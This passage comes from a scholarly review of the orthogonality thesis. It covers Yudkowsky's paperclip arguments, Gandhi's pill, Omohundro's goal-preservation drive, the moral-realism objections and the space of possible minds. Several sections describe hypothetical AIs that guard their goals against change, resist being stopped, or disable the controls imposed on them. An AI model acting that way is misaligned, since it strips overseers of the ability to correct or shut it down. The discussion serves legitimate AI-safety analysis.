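Yudkowsky's thought experiment about aliens who pay for paperclips supplies the premise missing from Armstrong's list. Suppose aliens credibly offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. Yudkowsky points out that people would have no special intellectual difficulty in working out how to make a great many, and would still harvest food in the meantime. They would need to work out how many paperclips a policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces a lot. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to solve the same problems. The money gives humans a reason to work on these problems but doesn't help solve them, so the agent could plan at least as well as the humans.

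An agent that cares only about making paperclips could still have reason to study science. A critic may say that it would have no curiosity about electromagnetism, for example, and would fall behind curious agents. But if studying electromagnetism would help it make paperclips, an agent at least as good at planning as the critic would realize this too.

Yudkowsky also considers whether arguments like this prove too much, since someone might use them to argue that a mind could believe 2 + 2 = 5 and still be highly intelligent. He thinks the cases differ because an agent that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would make mistakes when it counted its paperclips or anything else, whereas wanting paperclips doesn't distort any prediction.

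The more damaging objection came from a commenter on his entry, who read the argument as being about how hard goals are to accomplish, not how hard they are to hold. Humans working for the aliens already have stable minds with human motives, but it could still be difficult to build a stable mind that wants paperclips instead. Yudkowsky accepts that special difficulties in keeping a goal would count against the strong form, so he needs another argument to show there are none.

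Armstrong suggests a way to turn the hired planner into an agent that has the goal itself. A person held at gunpoint might do almost anything the gunman wanted, with their intelligence unchanged. Armstrong proposes building both gunman and hostage into one machine. The hostage is an intelligent system that cares most about surviving, and the gunman is a simple program that punishes or erases it if there are too few paperclips. By Armstrong's informal test for having a goal, the whole machine might count as having paperclips as its goal. However, the intelligent part has a strong reason to disable the program. Armstrong expects that a humanlike subagent would come to adopt the imposed goal, as hostages sometimes do, but this is a claim about human psychology and may not hold for other minds.

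The main argument for the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is a thought experiment in which aliens offer to pay humans to make paperclips. It shows that planning to make paperclips is no harder for an agent that wants them for their own sake than for humans who want the payment, because both have the same task. It doesn't settle whether an intelligent agent could go on wanting paperclips.

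### Gandhi's pill

Yudkowsky argues that an agent able to rewrite itself would try to keep its goal as it became more intelligent. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to be murdered and would expect to murder them after taking it. Likewise, a paperclip maximizer would refuse to start valuing sapient life instead, because it would judge the change by its current goal and predict that its future self would make fewer paperclips.

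*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces the general claim to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008, before the thesis had its standard wording, that any efficient goal-directed system would tend to protect its goal from changes, even if nobody had programmed it to. Exceptions include the machine in the previous section that changes its goal to placate its programmers.

Yudkowsky argues that the same reasoning does not make beliefs permanent. A person who thinks the sky is green might refuse to become someone who thinks it is blue, because they would expect that future self to be wrong. But they can also expect to form more accurate beliefs by looking at the sky and updating on what they see. A paperclip maximizer has no corresponding reason to let its goal depend on an observation, since it wouldn't expect this to result in more paperclips.

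Armstrong extends the point to designers. Those who build a superintelligence to achieve G are less likely to succeed if it has a different goal, so they will try to prevent any drift they suspect. Anyone who expects all superintelligences to converge on a few goals must believe that every such effort would fail. Armstrong adds that if designers do keep missing their intended goals, accidents and faulty implementation might make the resulting goals more varied.

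These arguments concern what agents would try to do, not whether they would succeed. The commenter who distinguished holding goals from accomplishing them also noted that Gandhi's refusal doesn't show that an agent can become arbitrarily powerful while preserving its preferences. Someone with circular preferences might protect them and lose a little money each time they cycle through them. Another commenter, on Armstrong's draft, used this distinction to propose a weaker denial of the thesis, in which efficient agents with nearly any goal could exist, but if their values could drift at all, they would soon drift towards the "right" ones.

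Yudkowsky's evidence on this point is mathematical work on "tiling agents", formal models of agents that build successors with the same goal. He reports that by early 2017 researchers had described agents that could reason about themselves, cope with uncertainty about logic and remain stable, with any utility function their designers chose. These agents needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of size *n* took 2^(2^*n*) steps, one of size 5 would take about four billion steps and one of size 10 about 10³⁰⁸. The models are good evidence that self-reflection doesn't in principle destroy arbitrary goals, but much weaker evidence about physically possible agents, whose designers would have to reduce the computation enormously without losing that stability.

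Armstrong's restricted thesis is only that a highly intelligent agent with a given goal could exist at some moment, so it doesn't depend on the argument that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. That argument matters to anyone who expects a machine to keep its goal as it becomes more intelligent.

### The range of human motives

Humans are the only general intelligences available as evidence so far. Armstrong observes that they include religious saints, serial killers, firefighters, conceptual artists and people who used to enjoy watching torture. He argues that an AI of human-level intelligence could have any goal that a human has ever had, because the AI could at least be a digital copy of that person's brain. Builders could then extend the range of goals by rewarding a saint for ever more saintly behaviour, or by taking a charity worker obsessed with saving distant lives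 and replacing "saving lives" with "maximizing paperclips". He admits that this replacement is more speculative.

Commenters on the draft doubted that human motives vary as much as the examples suggest. Some people with strong fetishes would be happy without them, and some serial killers dislike their compulsion, so they may not endorse these goals. Armstrong answered that he needed only some genuine examples. A deeper doubt is that everyone might want much the same thing, such as pleasure and the avoidance of pain, and just pursue it in different ways. One commenter gave the example of heroin, which can replace first-time users' varied ambitions with a single one because their brains have such similar reward systems.

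Armstrong gives this doubt some support when he writes that instrumental goals seem far more varied in humans than final ones. He offers examples rather than data, and he doesn't compare the intelligence of the people he lists. Still, if a saint and a torturer can be about equally clever, human-level intelligence is compatible with quite different conduct. The argument makes a good case for the buildable version when applied to human-level machines with goals that humans have had. It provides little evidence about superintelligence or goals that no human has had.

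### Whether separate goals cost efficiency

Under the strong form of the thesis, an unusual goal does not make an agent less efficient. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's entry, Christiano wrote that the only robust argument for orthogonality is that unbounded agents can probably have any goal. He found even that argument "a bit dicey", and it doesn't address efficiency, because a very inefficient search can succeed with enough computing power.

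One of his worries was that the most useful algorithms may be those that fundamentally optimize sensory input, like AIXI. An agent with a goal in the outside world might then have to spend a constant fraction of its resources redirecting these algorithms toward that goal, however advanced it became.

Christiano also doubted that an agent could have large bodies of "generic" competence that work equally well for any goal. Suppose a system uses one billionth of its storage to represent its goal. A component with fewer than a billion bits then holds, on average, less than one bit of information about that goal. If components of that size have to behave differently for different goals, the system must store more about its goal, and a complicated goal will take more storage than a simple one. The agent could instead store an indirect description, such as "whatever is written in the envelope over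 there", but even this might take more space than the simplest goals do. For such reasons, Christiano thought orthogonality was more likely to fail for human values than for a goal like making paperclips.

He offered these only as possibilities and thought general ignorance was a better reason for doubt than any one of them. A small loss would still pass Yudkowsky's 95% test. But Christiano also warned that people can easily make a sloppy argument that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective, so the claim that the loss would be small needs its own argument.

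In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge (2023) describes a machine learning system with three separate parts: a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function that ranks those consequences, and a planner that uses both to choose actions. Engineers could replace any of these parts. Many systems trained by reinforcement learning don't have these separate parts, because they learn directly which actions to take or how valuable situations are.

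If a robot finds the kitchen using a map and a planner, its owner can send it to the garage by changing the destination. If it has only learned which way to turn at each door to reach the kitchen, it may have to start learning again. But following learned turns takes much less computation, because the robot doesn't have to plan a route each time. It can also ignore facts about the house that don't help it reach the kitchen, while a fully flexible robot would have to learn facts that might matter for any of an immense number of other goals. Millidge therefore regards complete separation of goals from intelligence as one end of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, with humans and powerful deep-learning systems somewhere between the extremes.

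Later research is consistent with parts of this argument. Vakalis (2026), in *The Rank-One Corner*, argues that a task needs only a few predictive coordinates from a world model. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, report that methods with a world model have given impressive results across many benchmarks but are complex and slow to run. They looked for a simpler, faster method that would also work across many kinds of problem. However, a training method that can train an agent for any of a hundred tasks need not produce one agent that can switch between them.

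The same distinction limits what Millidge's argument can refute. In the forum version of *Orthogonality is expensive* he separates orthogonality in design, which means that people can build an AGI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that one AGI can switch between arbitrary goals while operating. He says he is discussing only the latter. At first he said so in a footnote. After a reader complained that design was the core of the thesis, he moved the distinction into the main text and conceded that he needed a better name, perhaps "well factoredness". For a fixed high level of intelligence, the two claims are:

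Design: (nearly all *g*) (∃ *a*): *a* pursues *g*

Runtime: (∃ *a*) (nearly all *g*): *a* can switch to *g* and pursue it

The thesis resembles the first formula, which Millidge's trade-off doesn't affect. The trade-off makes the second formula harder to satisfy. It also weakens the replaceable-goal argument for trained systems, because changing a finished system's reward function may ruin its performance, and its builders would then have to train a new one.

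The trade-off between flexibility and specialization may even help the strong form. An agent that makes paperclips because aliens pay for them has to stay flexible in case they start paying for something else, while an agent that wants only paperclips can specialize. The strong form would be weaker if specialized shortcuts were much better for some goals than for others, which is close to Christiano's worry about generic competence. Millidge doesn't estimate how steep the trade-off is for very capable systems, though he expects it to determine whether the future contains a single general AI, several, or many narrow ones.

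A reader of the forum version suggested that foundation models, which developers train on very broad data, have an intermediate kind of flexibility. They can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, roughly any goal a human might have. A highly intelligent paperclip maximizer would need much of the same breadth, because to make paperclips on a large scale it would have to understand physics, supply chains and the people who might try to stop it. An agent with almost any other ambitious goal could use that knowledge too.

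## Objections that intelligence shapes goals

A paperclip maximizer would have to understand human morality, perhaps better than humans do, to get past the people who might stop it. Several philosophers doubt that anything could understand morality so well and still care only about paperclips. Some of them think such a mind is impossible, and if they are right about a large class of goals, the orthogonality thesis is false. Others think it is only unlikely, which is compatible with the thesis.

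### Moral truths that motivate whoever knows them

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, an article in the philosophy journal *Analysis*, discusses an argument for impossibility that starts from three views about ethics:

1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. People can know these truths, so a superintelligence would know them (the denial of moral scepticism).
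3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it (moral internalism).

It seems to follow that a superintelligence would know what it ought to do and want to do it.

Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, in which about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. The argument requires both views, but the totals show only that somewhere between about 7% and 41% of the specialists hold both. Dung expects that realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism.

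Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that a moral judgment motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither. Other internalists say that stronger desires can outweigh the motive. The argument therefore needs the strong version, in which the judgment motivates everyone, and it also needs the motive to outweigh the superintelligence's other desires.

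Dung replies to the strong version with the amoralist, a person who understands ethics very well and doesn't care about it. She might be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice and feels no pull to follow it. Strong internalists usually allow that such a person could exist but deny that she makes genuine moral judgments, perhaps because by "wrong" she only means what other people call wrong. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that said killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Their theory is therefore about how to classify the machine's statements, and it doesn't show that nobody could build the machine.

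This resembles Bostrom's suggestion that a superb planner might lack the ability to grasp moral facts. Such an agent would not be fully rational, but it might be no less powerful.

A moral realist may doubt that a superintelligence could lack the ability to recognize moral truths. It would have to learn mathematics and work out what is possible and what is necessary, none of which can be learned by observation alone. The realist would find it strange for such a good reasoner to fail only at ethics, like a brilliant biologist who could never see that evolution had happened. This is a reasonable argument that the blind spot is unlikely, but it doesn't show that it is impossible. The comparison is also imperfect. A biologist who rejects evolution will make bad predictions, and a bad mathematician will eventually contradict herself. A machine that denies that suffering is bad doesn't have to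 do either, so the usual ways of discovering a mistake might never reveal this one.

Yudkowsky uses "universalist moral internalism" for the view that, by definition, what is right must motivate every mind that understands it. He thinks most modern internalists make a more modest claim, roughly that when people call something right, part of what they mean is that it motivates them. The universalist view conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, and he lists six ways to resolve the conflict.

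| Response | What it means for the paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|
| The reasoning about it has a hidden flaw | It may be impossible |
| It isn't truly intelligent | It can still build Dyson spheres |
| It doesn't truly understand what is right | It can still predict what humans will say and think about right and wrong |
| It isn't an intact mind | It must be worse at some practical task |
| Nothing is right, because a true moral argument would compel everyone | It carries on as before |
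| What is right need not motivate every mind | It is possible, and some things may still be right |

Only the responses that appeal to a hidden flaw or a defective mind imply a limit on what the machine could do, and anyone who gives one of them needs to explain the flaw or defect. Saying that the machine isn't intelligent or doesn't understand morality only changes how we describe it. The nihilist's response seems an overreaction, since a moral argument could be sound even if a machine ignored it, and the last response requires us to give up the least.

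The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that all moralities are equally justified. Yudkowsky points out that if a paperclip maximizer rewrote its own code, an observer could learn from its choice which code makes more paperclips, but nothing about what is right.

### Goals that might be irrational

Parfit imagines a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays but has no false beliefs. He knows that the pain will be his, that it will hurt as much as on any other day, and that "Tuesday" is just a label. If his preference is still irrational, other final goals might be too, and turning people into paperclips seems a plausible example. A fully rational superintelligence would not have such a goal.

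Parfit's description supports Bostrom's reply that the man could still be excellent at finding means to his ends. The man isn't missing any fact, so greater skill at discovering facts would not obviously cure him.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks the man would be bad at finding means to his ends after all. He borrows a more detailed version of the case from the philosopher Sharon Street, who calls the agent Hortense. To save a little money on anaesthetic, Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel. She might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, but her Tuesday self will know the whole plan and try to defeat it. Bostrom holds that agents normally have an instrumental reason to preserve their final goals. Hortense seems to change hers twice a week, so by that standard she is a poor instrumental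 reasoner.

This is a good objection to Bostrom's use of the example, but it doesn't apply to the paperclip maximizer. Hortense's problem is that she doesn't care about Tuesday's pain until Tuesday, when she cares a great deal. A machine that always wants paperclips has no such conflict with its future self. At most, her case shows that goals that conflict with themselves over time belong on the list of exceptions.

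The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show that every agent must accept a moral principle, whatever its goals. In outline, he argued as follows:

1. An agent acts for some purpose, which it regards as good.
2. It needs freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so it must regard these as necessary goods.
3. It must therefore claim a right to them, which means holding that others ought not to interfere.
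4. Its only ground for this claim is that it is an agent with purposes, so it must grant the same right to every other such agent.

He called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as their own, and an agent that rejects it contradicts itself. Kornai, one of the believers in supermorality whom Armstrong cites, hopes to use such reasoning to guarantee that artificial general intelligences pose no existential threat. He wants a mathematical guarantee because he thinks no physical safety mechanism could restrain them. Such a guarantee would rule out some of the worst outcomes that the orthogonality thesis allows, but it would not promise good ones.

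If this argument worked, it would make some combinations of intelligence and goal impossible, at least for agents that reason consistently. Its weak point is the step from needing something to claiming a right to it. A chess player needs to keep her king safe, but she doesn't think her opponent has a duty to spare it. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer could need freedom from interference and secure it with locks, bribes or force, without ever claiming a right to it. It could then deny that freedom to others without contradicting itself.

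### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis under Bostrom's definition of intelligence but deny that it can support the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity. They reconstruct that argument as combining the orthogonality thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.

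They think "intelligence" in the first premise means a higher level of general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. They say each premise is true in its own sense, but the conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing in both.

If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, a machine that greatly exceeded humans in almost every domain should be able to reflect on its goals and sometimes revise them for ethical reasons, as humans can. Müller and Cannon think it would take "very substantial new arguments" to make orthogonality credible for such a machine.

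Suppose instead that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. A chess program can be far better than any human at chess and have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the game and realize, for instance, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Adults also think beyond a game when they let a child win because the child's enjoyment matters more. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a machine could think about being switched off but not about whether something matters more than winning.

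They illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who fear AI suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances, but could never think, "Some things are more important than me winning at Go."

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a superintelligence could consider any thought a human can, but would not necessarily accept it as true. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, and it may also make a mind less likely to believe some of the claims on Müller and Cannon's list.

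One of these is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer victories at Go, the claim is false, because the number of victories is among the things held equal. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree without changing its plans, since it doesn't care about the commandments. The claim would stop the machine only if it stated an objective moral truth that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then obey. Häggström calls this combination of assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". They are essentially the three premises Dung discusses, plus the requirement that the moral motive overrides the agent's other motives.

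The ambiguity that Müller and Cannon found does little by itself to undermine the orthogonality thesis. An agent can be general, able to think about anything, including its own goals, and still use all its thinking to serve one goal. Müller and Cannon anticipate a version of this reply, in which a machine has moral insight without moral motivation, and they question whether that is possible. Their doubt is reasonable, but it makes the dispute depend again on whether moral internalism is true.

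Whether intelligence can be defined neutrally is a separate question. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that it can't, because "intelligence", like "health", is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Deciding which behaviour counts as intelligent partly means deciding which behaviour is desirable. For example, OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by performance at "economically valuable work", which gives other work less importance. Another proposed test is whether a machine can go into an average American home and make coffee, which gives weight to physical skills that other definitions leave out.

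A critic could build on this and say that judging ends is part of intelligence, so an agent devoted to paperclips can't be very intelligent. That claim is stronger than the one made by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who mainly discuss the values of the people who define and measure intelligence. Those people could value very different things from the agent they are testing.

Their argument does make intelligence harder to place on a single scale than Bostrom's axis suggests. Anyone who measures an agent's success across a wide range of environments has to decide how much each environment counts. People who weight the environments differently may disagree about whether a brilliant mathematician ranks above a brilliant negotiator. The thesis can still hold if agents near the top of either ranking could have almost any goal.

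### A paperclip maximizer reflects on its goal

Müller and Cannon list four ways a superintelligence might fail to improve its goals by reflection. It might be unable to reflect on them, choose not to, never revise them, or revise them and not act on the result. Häggström rejects the first because a superintelligence can do what humans can. He also rejects the last because he defines an AI's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. He is unsure how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal and thinks this might depend on its design.

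His main claim is that reflection would rarely change the goal, just as Gandhi would refuse the pill. A paperclip maximizer that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal can only compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view and recognize that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier, then switch to that".

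He does allow for exceptions like the villain with the scanner in the paper by Miller and colleagues. In his version, a more powerful AI adds a reward to the threat. If the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, the more powerful AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The machine then gives up its goal for the sake of paperclips, not because of any moral insight.

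Häggström admits that his answer to Lindenfors has "a bit of circularity to it". He assumes that a mind could have paperclips as a stable final goal, which someone who accepts the Moral Realism Tall Order denies. His account shows that a paperclip maximizer could reflect without contradicting itself, provided that its goal governs its reflection, but it can't rule out that a moral truth would stop it. Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true, but he thinks it should get a probability above zero, which would somewhat lower the estimated risk from AI.

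Dung considers a more ordinary objection, that humans regularly reflect on their final goals and change them. He suggests that our final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't wholly convincing, since a hunger striker puts a cause above eating, although she presumably still feels the drive. He also suggests that intelligence and goals might depend on each other in humans but not in machines. That would be enough for the thesis, which doesn't require every kind of mind to work the same way.

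At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström also pictures a machine's changing goal as a path through the set of all possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, most goals could be the end of such a path. If the Tall Order is right, every path leads to the one goal that morality prescribes. There may also be an intermediate number of endpoints, and designers would then have to start a machine close enough to a good one. Even a single endpoint would not refute Armstrong's version of the thesis, which requires an agent to have a given goal only for a moment.

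### Goals that a machine has to learn

Petersen's larger argument is that an ethical superintelligence is more probable than Bostrom allows, because nobody could write a goal of any real complexity into a machine in advance. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, paperclips so flimsy that they would snap at once, or paperclips in a computer simulation. If an object must have some chance of clipping paper to count as a paperclip, the machine also has a reason not to use up all the paper and the people, which makes it much less dangerous.

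The machine would therefore have to learn what its final goal is, which leads to a puzzle Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. To learn something, an agent needs a standard by which it can be wrong. But if it corrects its final goal by some standard, meeting that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Häggström's answer to Lindenfors relies on the same reasoning.

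Petersen proposes that an agent can reason about its goals by seeking coherence, which means trying to make its goals, beliefs and plans fit together without treating any of them as untouchable. For example, if its goal both requires and forbids paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres, it has to resolve the conflict. He argues that coherence is substantial enough to guide such reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, we can say that he has a new final goal or that he has learned what the happiness he always wanted consists of. Petersen thinks there is no sharp line between the two descriptions.

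This makes it easier to see how reasoning could affect final goals, but it doesn't show that the result would be ethical. Some Kantian philosophers think any fully coherent agent would be ethical. Petersen considers this highly controversial and mentions Allan Gibbard's counterexample, a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Petersen relies instead on further beliefs that he expects any superintelligence to have. He starts from the idea that a coherent agent must be able to count on its future selves, which Hortense can't do.

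Petersen's argument gives some reason to expect machines with complicated goals to reason about them, but a weaker reason to expect that reasoning to lead them to ethics. A paperclip maximizer has a good reason to cooperate with its future selves, because they will make paperclips. That reason doesn't extend to most humans, who won't. The machine could also settle every question about staples and nanometres without asking whether paperclips matter more than people. Some goals leave much less to settle. Bostrom's machine that calculates the decimals of pi, for example, already has an exact definition of what it is looking for.

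### Whether intelligence needs particular values

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) makes the most recent objection, a biological one that ties intelligence to an organism's survival needs. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry is judging its value and also, in effect, predicting that it is poisonous. Similarly, sight picks out dangers and opportunities rather than recording everything in view.

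On this account, an agent's values filter out what is irrelevant to it. Without them, an agent would face the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might matter to a decision. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of play, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities. The paper concludes that no physical machine could compute a realistic utility function, and that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to real-world intelligence.

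This is a claim about physical possibility, so it wouldn't refute Bostrom's logical version of the thesis. It also seems too strong. There are too many chess sequences for any machine to examine them all, but programs play better than any human by using rules of thumb to decide which moves deserve attention. The paper accepts this but argues that such rules depend heavily on the type of problem and don't obviously carry over to others. That is a real difficulty in building a general intelligence, but it applies equally to a machine that cares about people.

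Relevance also depends on the goal. A paperclip maximizer would need to notice steel prices but could usually ignore birdsong. The need for filters suggests that an intelligent agent must have many learned preferences about what to attend to, so making paperclips could not be its only preference. Those preferences might interfere with its goal, as when a person starts reading for an exam and ends up reading for pleasure. But the filters would have to suit the agent's own goal, and the biological argument gives no reason to expect them to resemble human values.

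The philosopher Peter Railton has proposed a closer connection between intelligence and morality. As Dung explains, Railton cites evidence about the cognitive deficits of psychopaths and suggests that people learn to respond to a situation's moral features together with its other features. If machines learned the same way, it might be hard to remove their moral responses without "serious impairment" of their intelligence. Railton argues only that immoral superintelligences may be unlikely, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis.

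Dung answers that this confuses moral reasoning with moral motivation, since a machine could excel at ethics without caring about it. But responding appropriately to someone's pain might include wanting to relieve it, in which case Railton's hypothesis is also about motivation. Even so, the evidence is about humans, who all learn with much the same kind of brain.

In a summary of his article, Dung reports a related observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few great scientists and other intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazism, with Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. This may be some evidence that intelligence and decency go together in people. It can't show that they must, because a single exception proves that a person can be intelligent without being decent. It also doesn't separate the effect of intelligence from that of the education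 and company that great scientists shared.

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways intelligence might make agents kinder. A more intelligent agent might see that kindness serves its own interests, it might have a kind disposition that lasts, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge each either insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers deliberately prepare for it. For example, kindness serves an agent's interests mainly while it still needs something from the people it is kind to.

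According to Dung, critics who make such objections can undermine the thesis only by showing that an agent must have particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He thinks those who argue from moral reasoning or moral internalism don't try to show this. Those who make the evolutionary objection do, but they establish at most that an agent needs some values or other.

Dung sees some evidence against any such requirement in reinforcement learning, where systems have become highly skilled at earning even pointless rewards. But video game points may be enough to train an expert player and not a scientist, and Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce the ability to solve many complex real-world problems.

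## What the space of possible minds contains

Railton and Aaronson take their evidence about intelligence and morality from humans. A common reply is that humans are a tiny sample of the space of possible minds, or mindspace, which is the set of all mind designs that could exist. The phrase comes from the philosopher Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds." In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the roboticist Murray Shanahan (2018) includes in this space the minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build.

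According to *The Universe of Minds* (2014), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, Sloman wanted to map this variety rather than sort the world into things with minds and things without. He hoped researchers would survey what different systems can do and then explain those abilities by how each system works internally. He thought the space had many gaps, so a mind can't always change into another by small steps. Several of his proposed distinctions concern goals, such as whether a system can put off pursuing a goal and whether it has motives about its own motives. In a later paper, *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, he urged researchers who discuss consciousness to study many kinds of minds, not only adult human ones.

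### Two pictures of the space

Yudkowsky's essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* maps the space of possible minds. All humans fit in a tiny dot, surrounded by a region of transhuman minds, which may be much smarter than humans but are still recognizably people. A larger region contains posthuman minds, which are anything a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the map holds minds in general, including AIs too strange to count even as posthuman. The whole map sits inside a still larger space of optimization processes, where Yudkowsky puts natural selection because it produces complex designs without being a mind. He thinks AIXI arguably belongs there too, because it couldn't recognize itself in a mirror despite having unlimited computing power.

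He drew the map to discourage people from asking what "AIs" will want. Humans resemble one another because they share a brain architecture, and a species that reproduces sexually can't vary too much. AIs in general share no architecture, so he compares the term "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck. A LessWrong wiki article (2009) lists things we can safely assume about a human stranger but not about an arbitrary alien or AI, such as that they feel anger and happiness, can see, and speak a language. However, AIs that people actually build in similar ways may have a good deal in common.

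Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in a much wider space of possible minds. He calls the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill close neighbours in that space, though their personalities seem vastly different. If their brains lay side by side, an observer might not be able to tell which was whose, and a microscope would show the same types of neuron in the same layers. People overestimate the distance between the two because they are used to comparing humans only with other humans.

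Writers still use such pictures. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, produced by a very specific kind of optimization. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, a talk that shares its title with Shanahan's piece, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) looks for minds even in plants and bacteria and argues against judging them all by the human mind. Yudkowsky's map is open to this complaint because he defines its inner regions by how they relate to humans.

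### What counts as one mind

Neither picture comes with a rule for when two minds are the same or how far apart they are. Two years before Sloman's paper, the computer scientist Jon Doyle had tried to define the set in *The Foundations of Psychology* (1982). He described cognitive science as "the study of all possible minds" and counted as a possible mind anything that fits a theory of its own internal states, provided the theory doesn't refer to the outside world. This definition covers systems as simple as a soda machine and as complex as Leo Tolstoy, as well as the US economy, *Hamlet* and the natural numbers. Doyle had mixed feelings about this, but he thought the science had to include bizarre and pointless minds to identify what makes them bizarre. He also included minds that are physically impossible in our universe, so his set suits the logical version of the orthogonality thesis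 better than the physical one.

Yampolskiy distinguishes minds much more finely than Doyle, who wanted to treat minds with the same structure as equivalent. He defines a mind as a computer program that would show intelligence if it had a suitable body. A program is a string of binary digits, which can be read as a whole number, so each mind has a unique number. To show that there are infinitely many minds, he imagines one whose favourite number is *N*, then a copy whose favourite is *N* + 1, another whose favourite is *N* + 2, and so on. He gets another infinite series from versions of a mind that pause after every step of computation, the first for one nanosecond, the second for two, and so on.

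Yampolskiy says that a simple procedure could, in principle, list every mind by going through the whole numbers and keeping those that encode one. However, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has a property like intelligence. He suggests a time limit for each check, but if the check involves running the program, any fixed limit will reject some of the slow minds in his second series.

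These proofs are sound if a single fact or a short delay is enough to make a different mind. By that standard, a person becomes a new mind whenever they learn something, which Yampolskiy recognizes as an old puzzle about personal identity. Other standards give very different numbers of minds. Yampolskiy quotes the Czech scientist Ivan Havel, who proposed an "intelligence space" with one axis for each ability, so minds with the same abilities share a point. Bostrom's graph has only two axes, for intelligence and final goals. The table applies five standards to two examples.

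| What counts as a point | Copies of a machine that differ only in their favourite number | Two equally able machines, one devoted to paperclips and one to people |
|---|---|---|
| A program with all its knowledge | Infinitely many points | Two |
| An architecture, without its knowledge or goals | One | One |
| A set of abilities | One | One |
| A level of intelligence with a final goal | One | Two |
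| A pattern of behaviour | As many as give different answers when someone asks for the number | Two, unless the first always pretends to be the second |

Even the idea of an individual may be unclear. Bostrom imagines software agents that swap memories, download skills and rewrite their personalities. He suggests that for some purposes it might be better to tell them apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories.

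The distance between two minds, like the total number of minds, depends on how it is measured. Suppose a program always picks the plan that leads to the most paperclips, and someone edits one instruction so that it picks the plan that leads to the fewest. The two versions are close together if distance measures differences in code, but about as far apart as two agents can be if it measures differences in behaviour, because one makes paperclips and the other destroys them. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that seemingly small differences can profoundly affect how a brain functions. Arendt and Hill were close in anatomy but may not have been close in other ways.

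This limits what the human dot can show about goals. People with similar brains could have very different goals, as Armstrong's saints and torturers suggest, and a machine designed nothing like a brain could want what an ordinary person wants. The pictures are a good reason not to assume that a machine will have human goals, but they don't show that its goals would be far from ours.

They don't show how intelligent other minds are either. *Artificial Fun* (2016) treats the space as the set of possible cognitive algorithms, notes that human minds can perform only a limited number of them, and concludes that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones. But the algorithms that humans can't perform include useless ones as well as highly effective ones, and Yampolskiy's pauses alone yield infinitely many minds that think more slowly than any person. When both groups are infinite,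 "most" has no clear meaning without a way to compare them.

### Minds without a fixed goal

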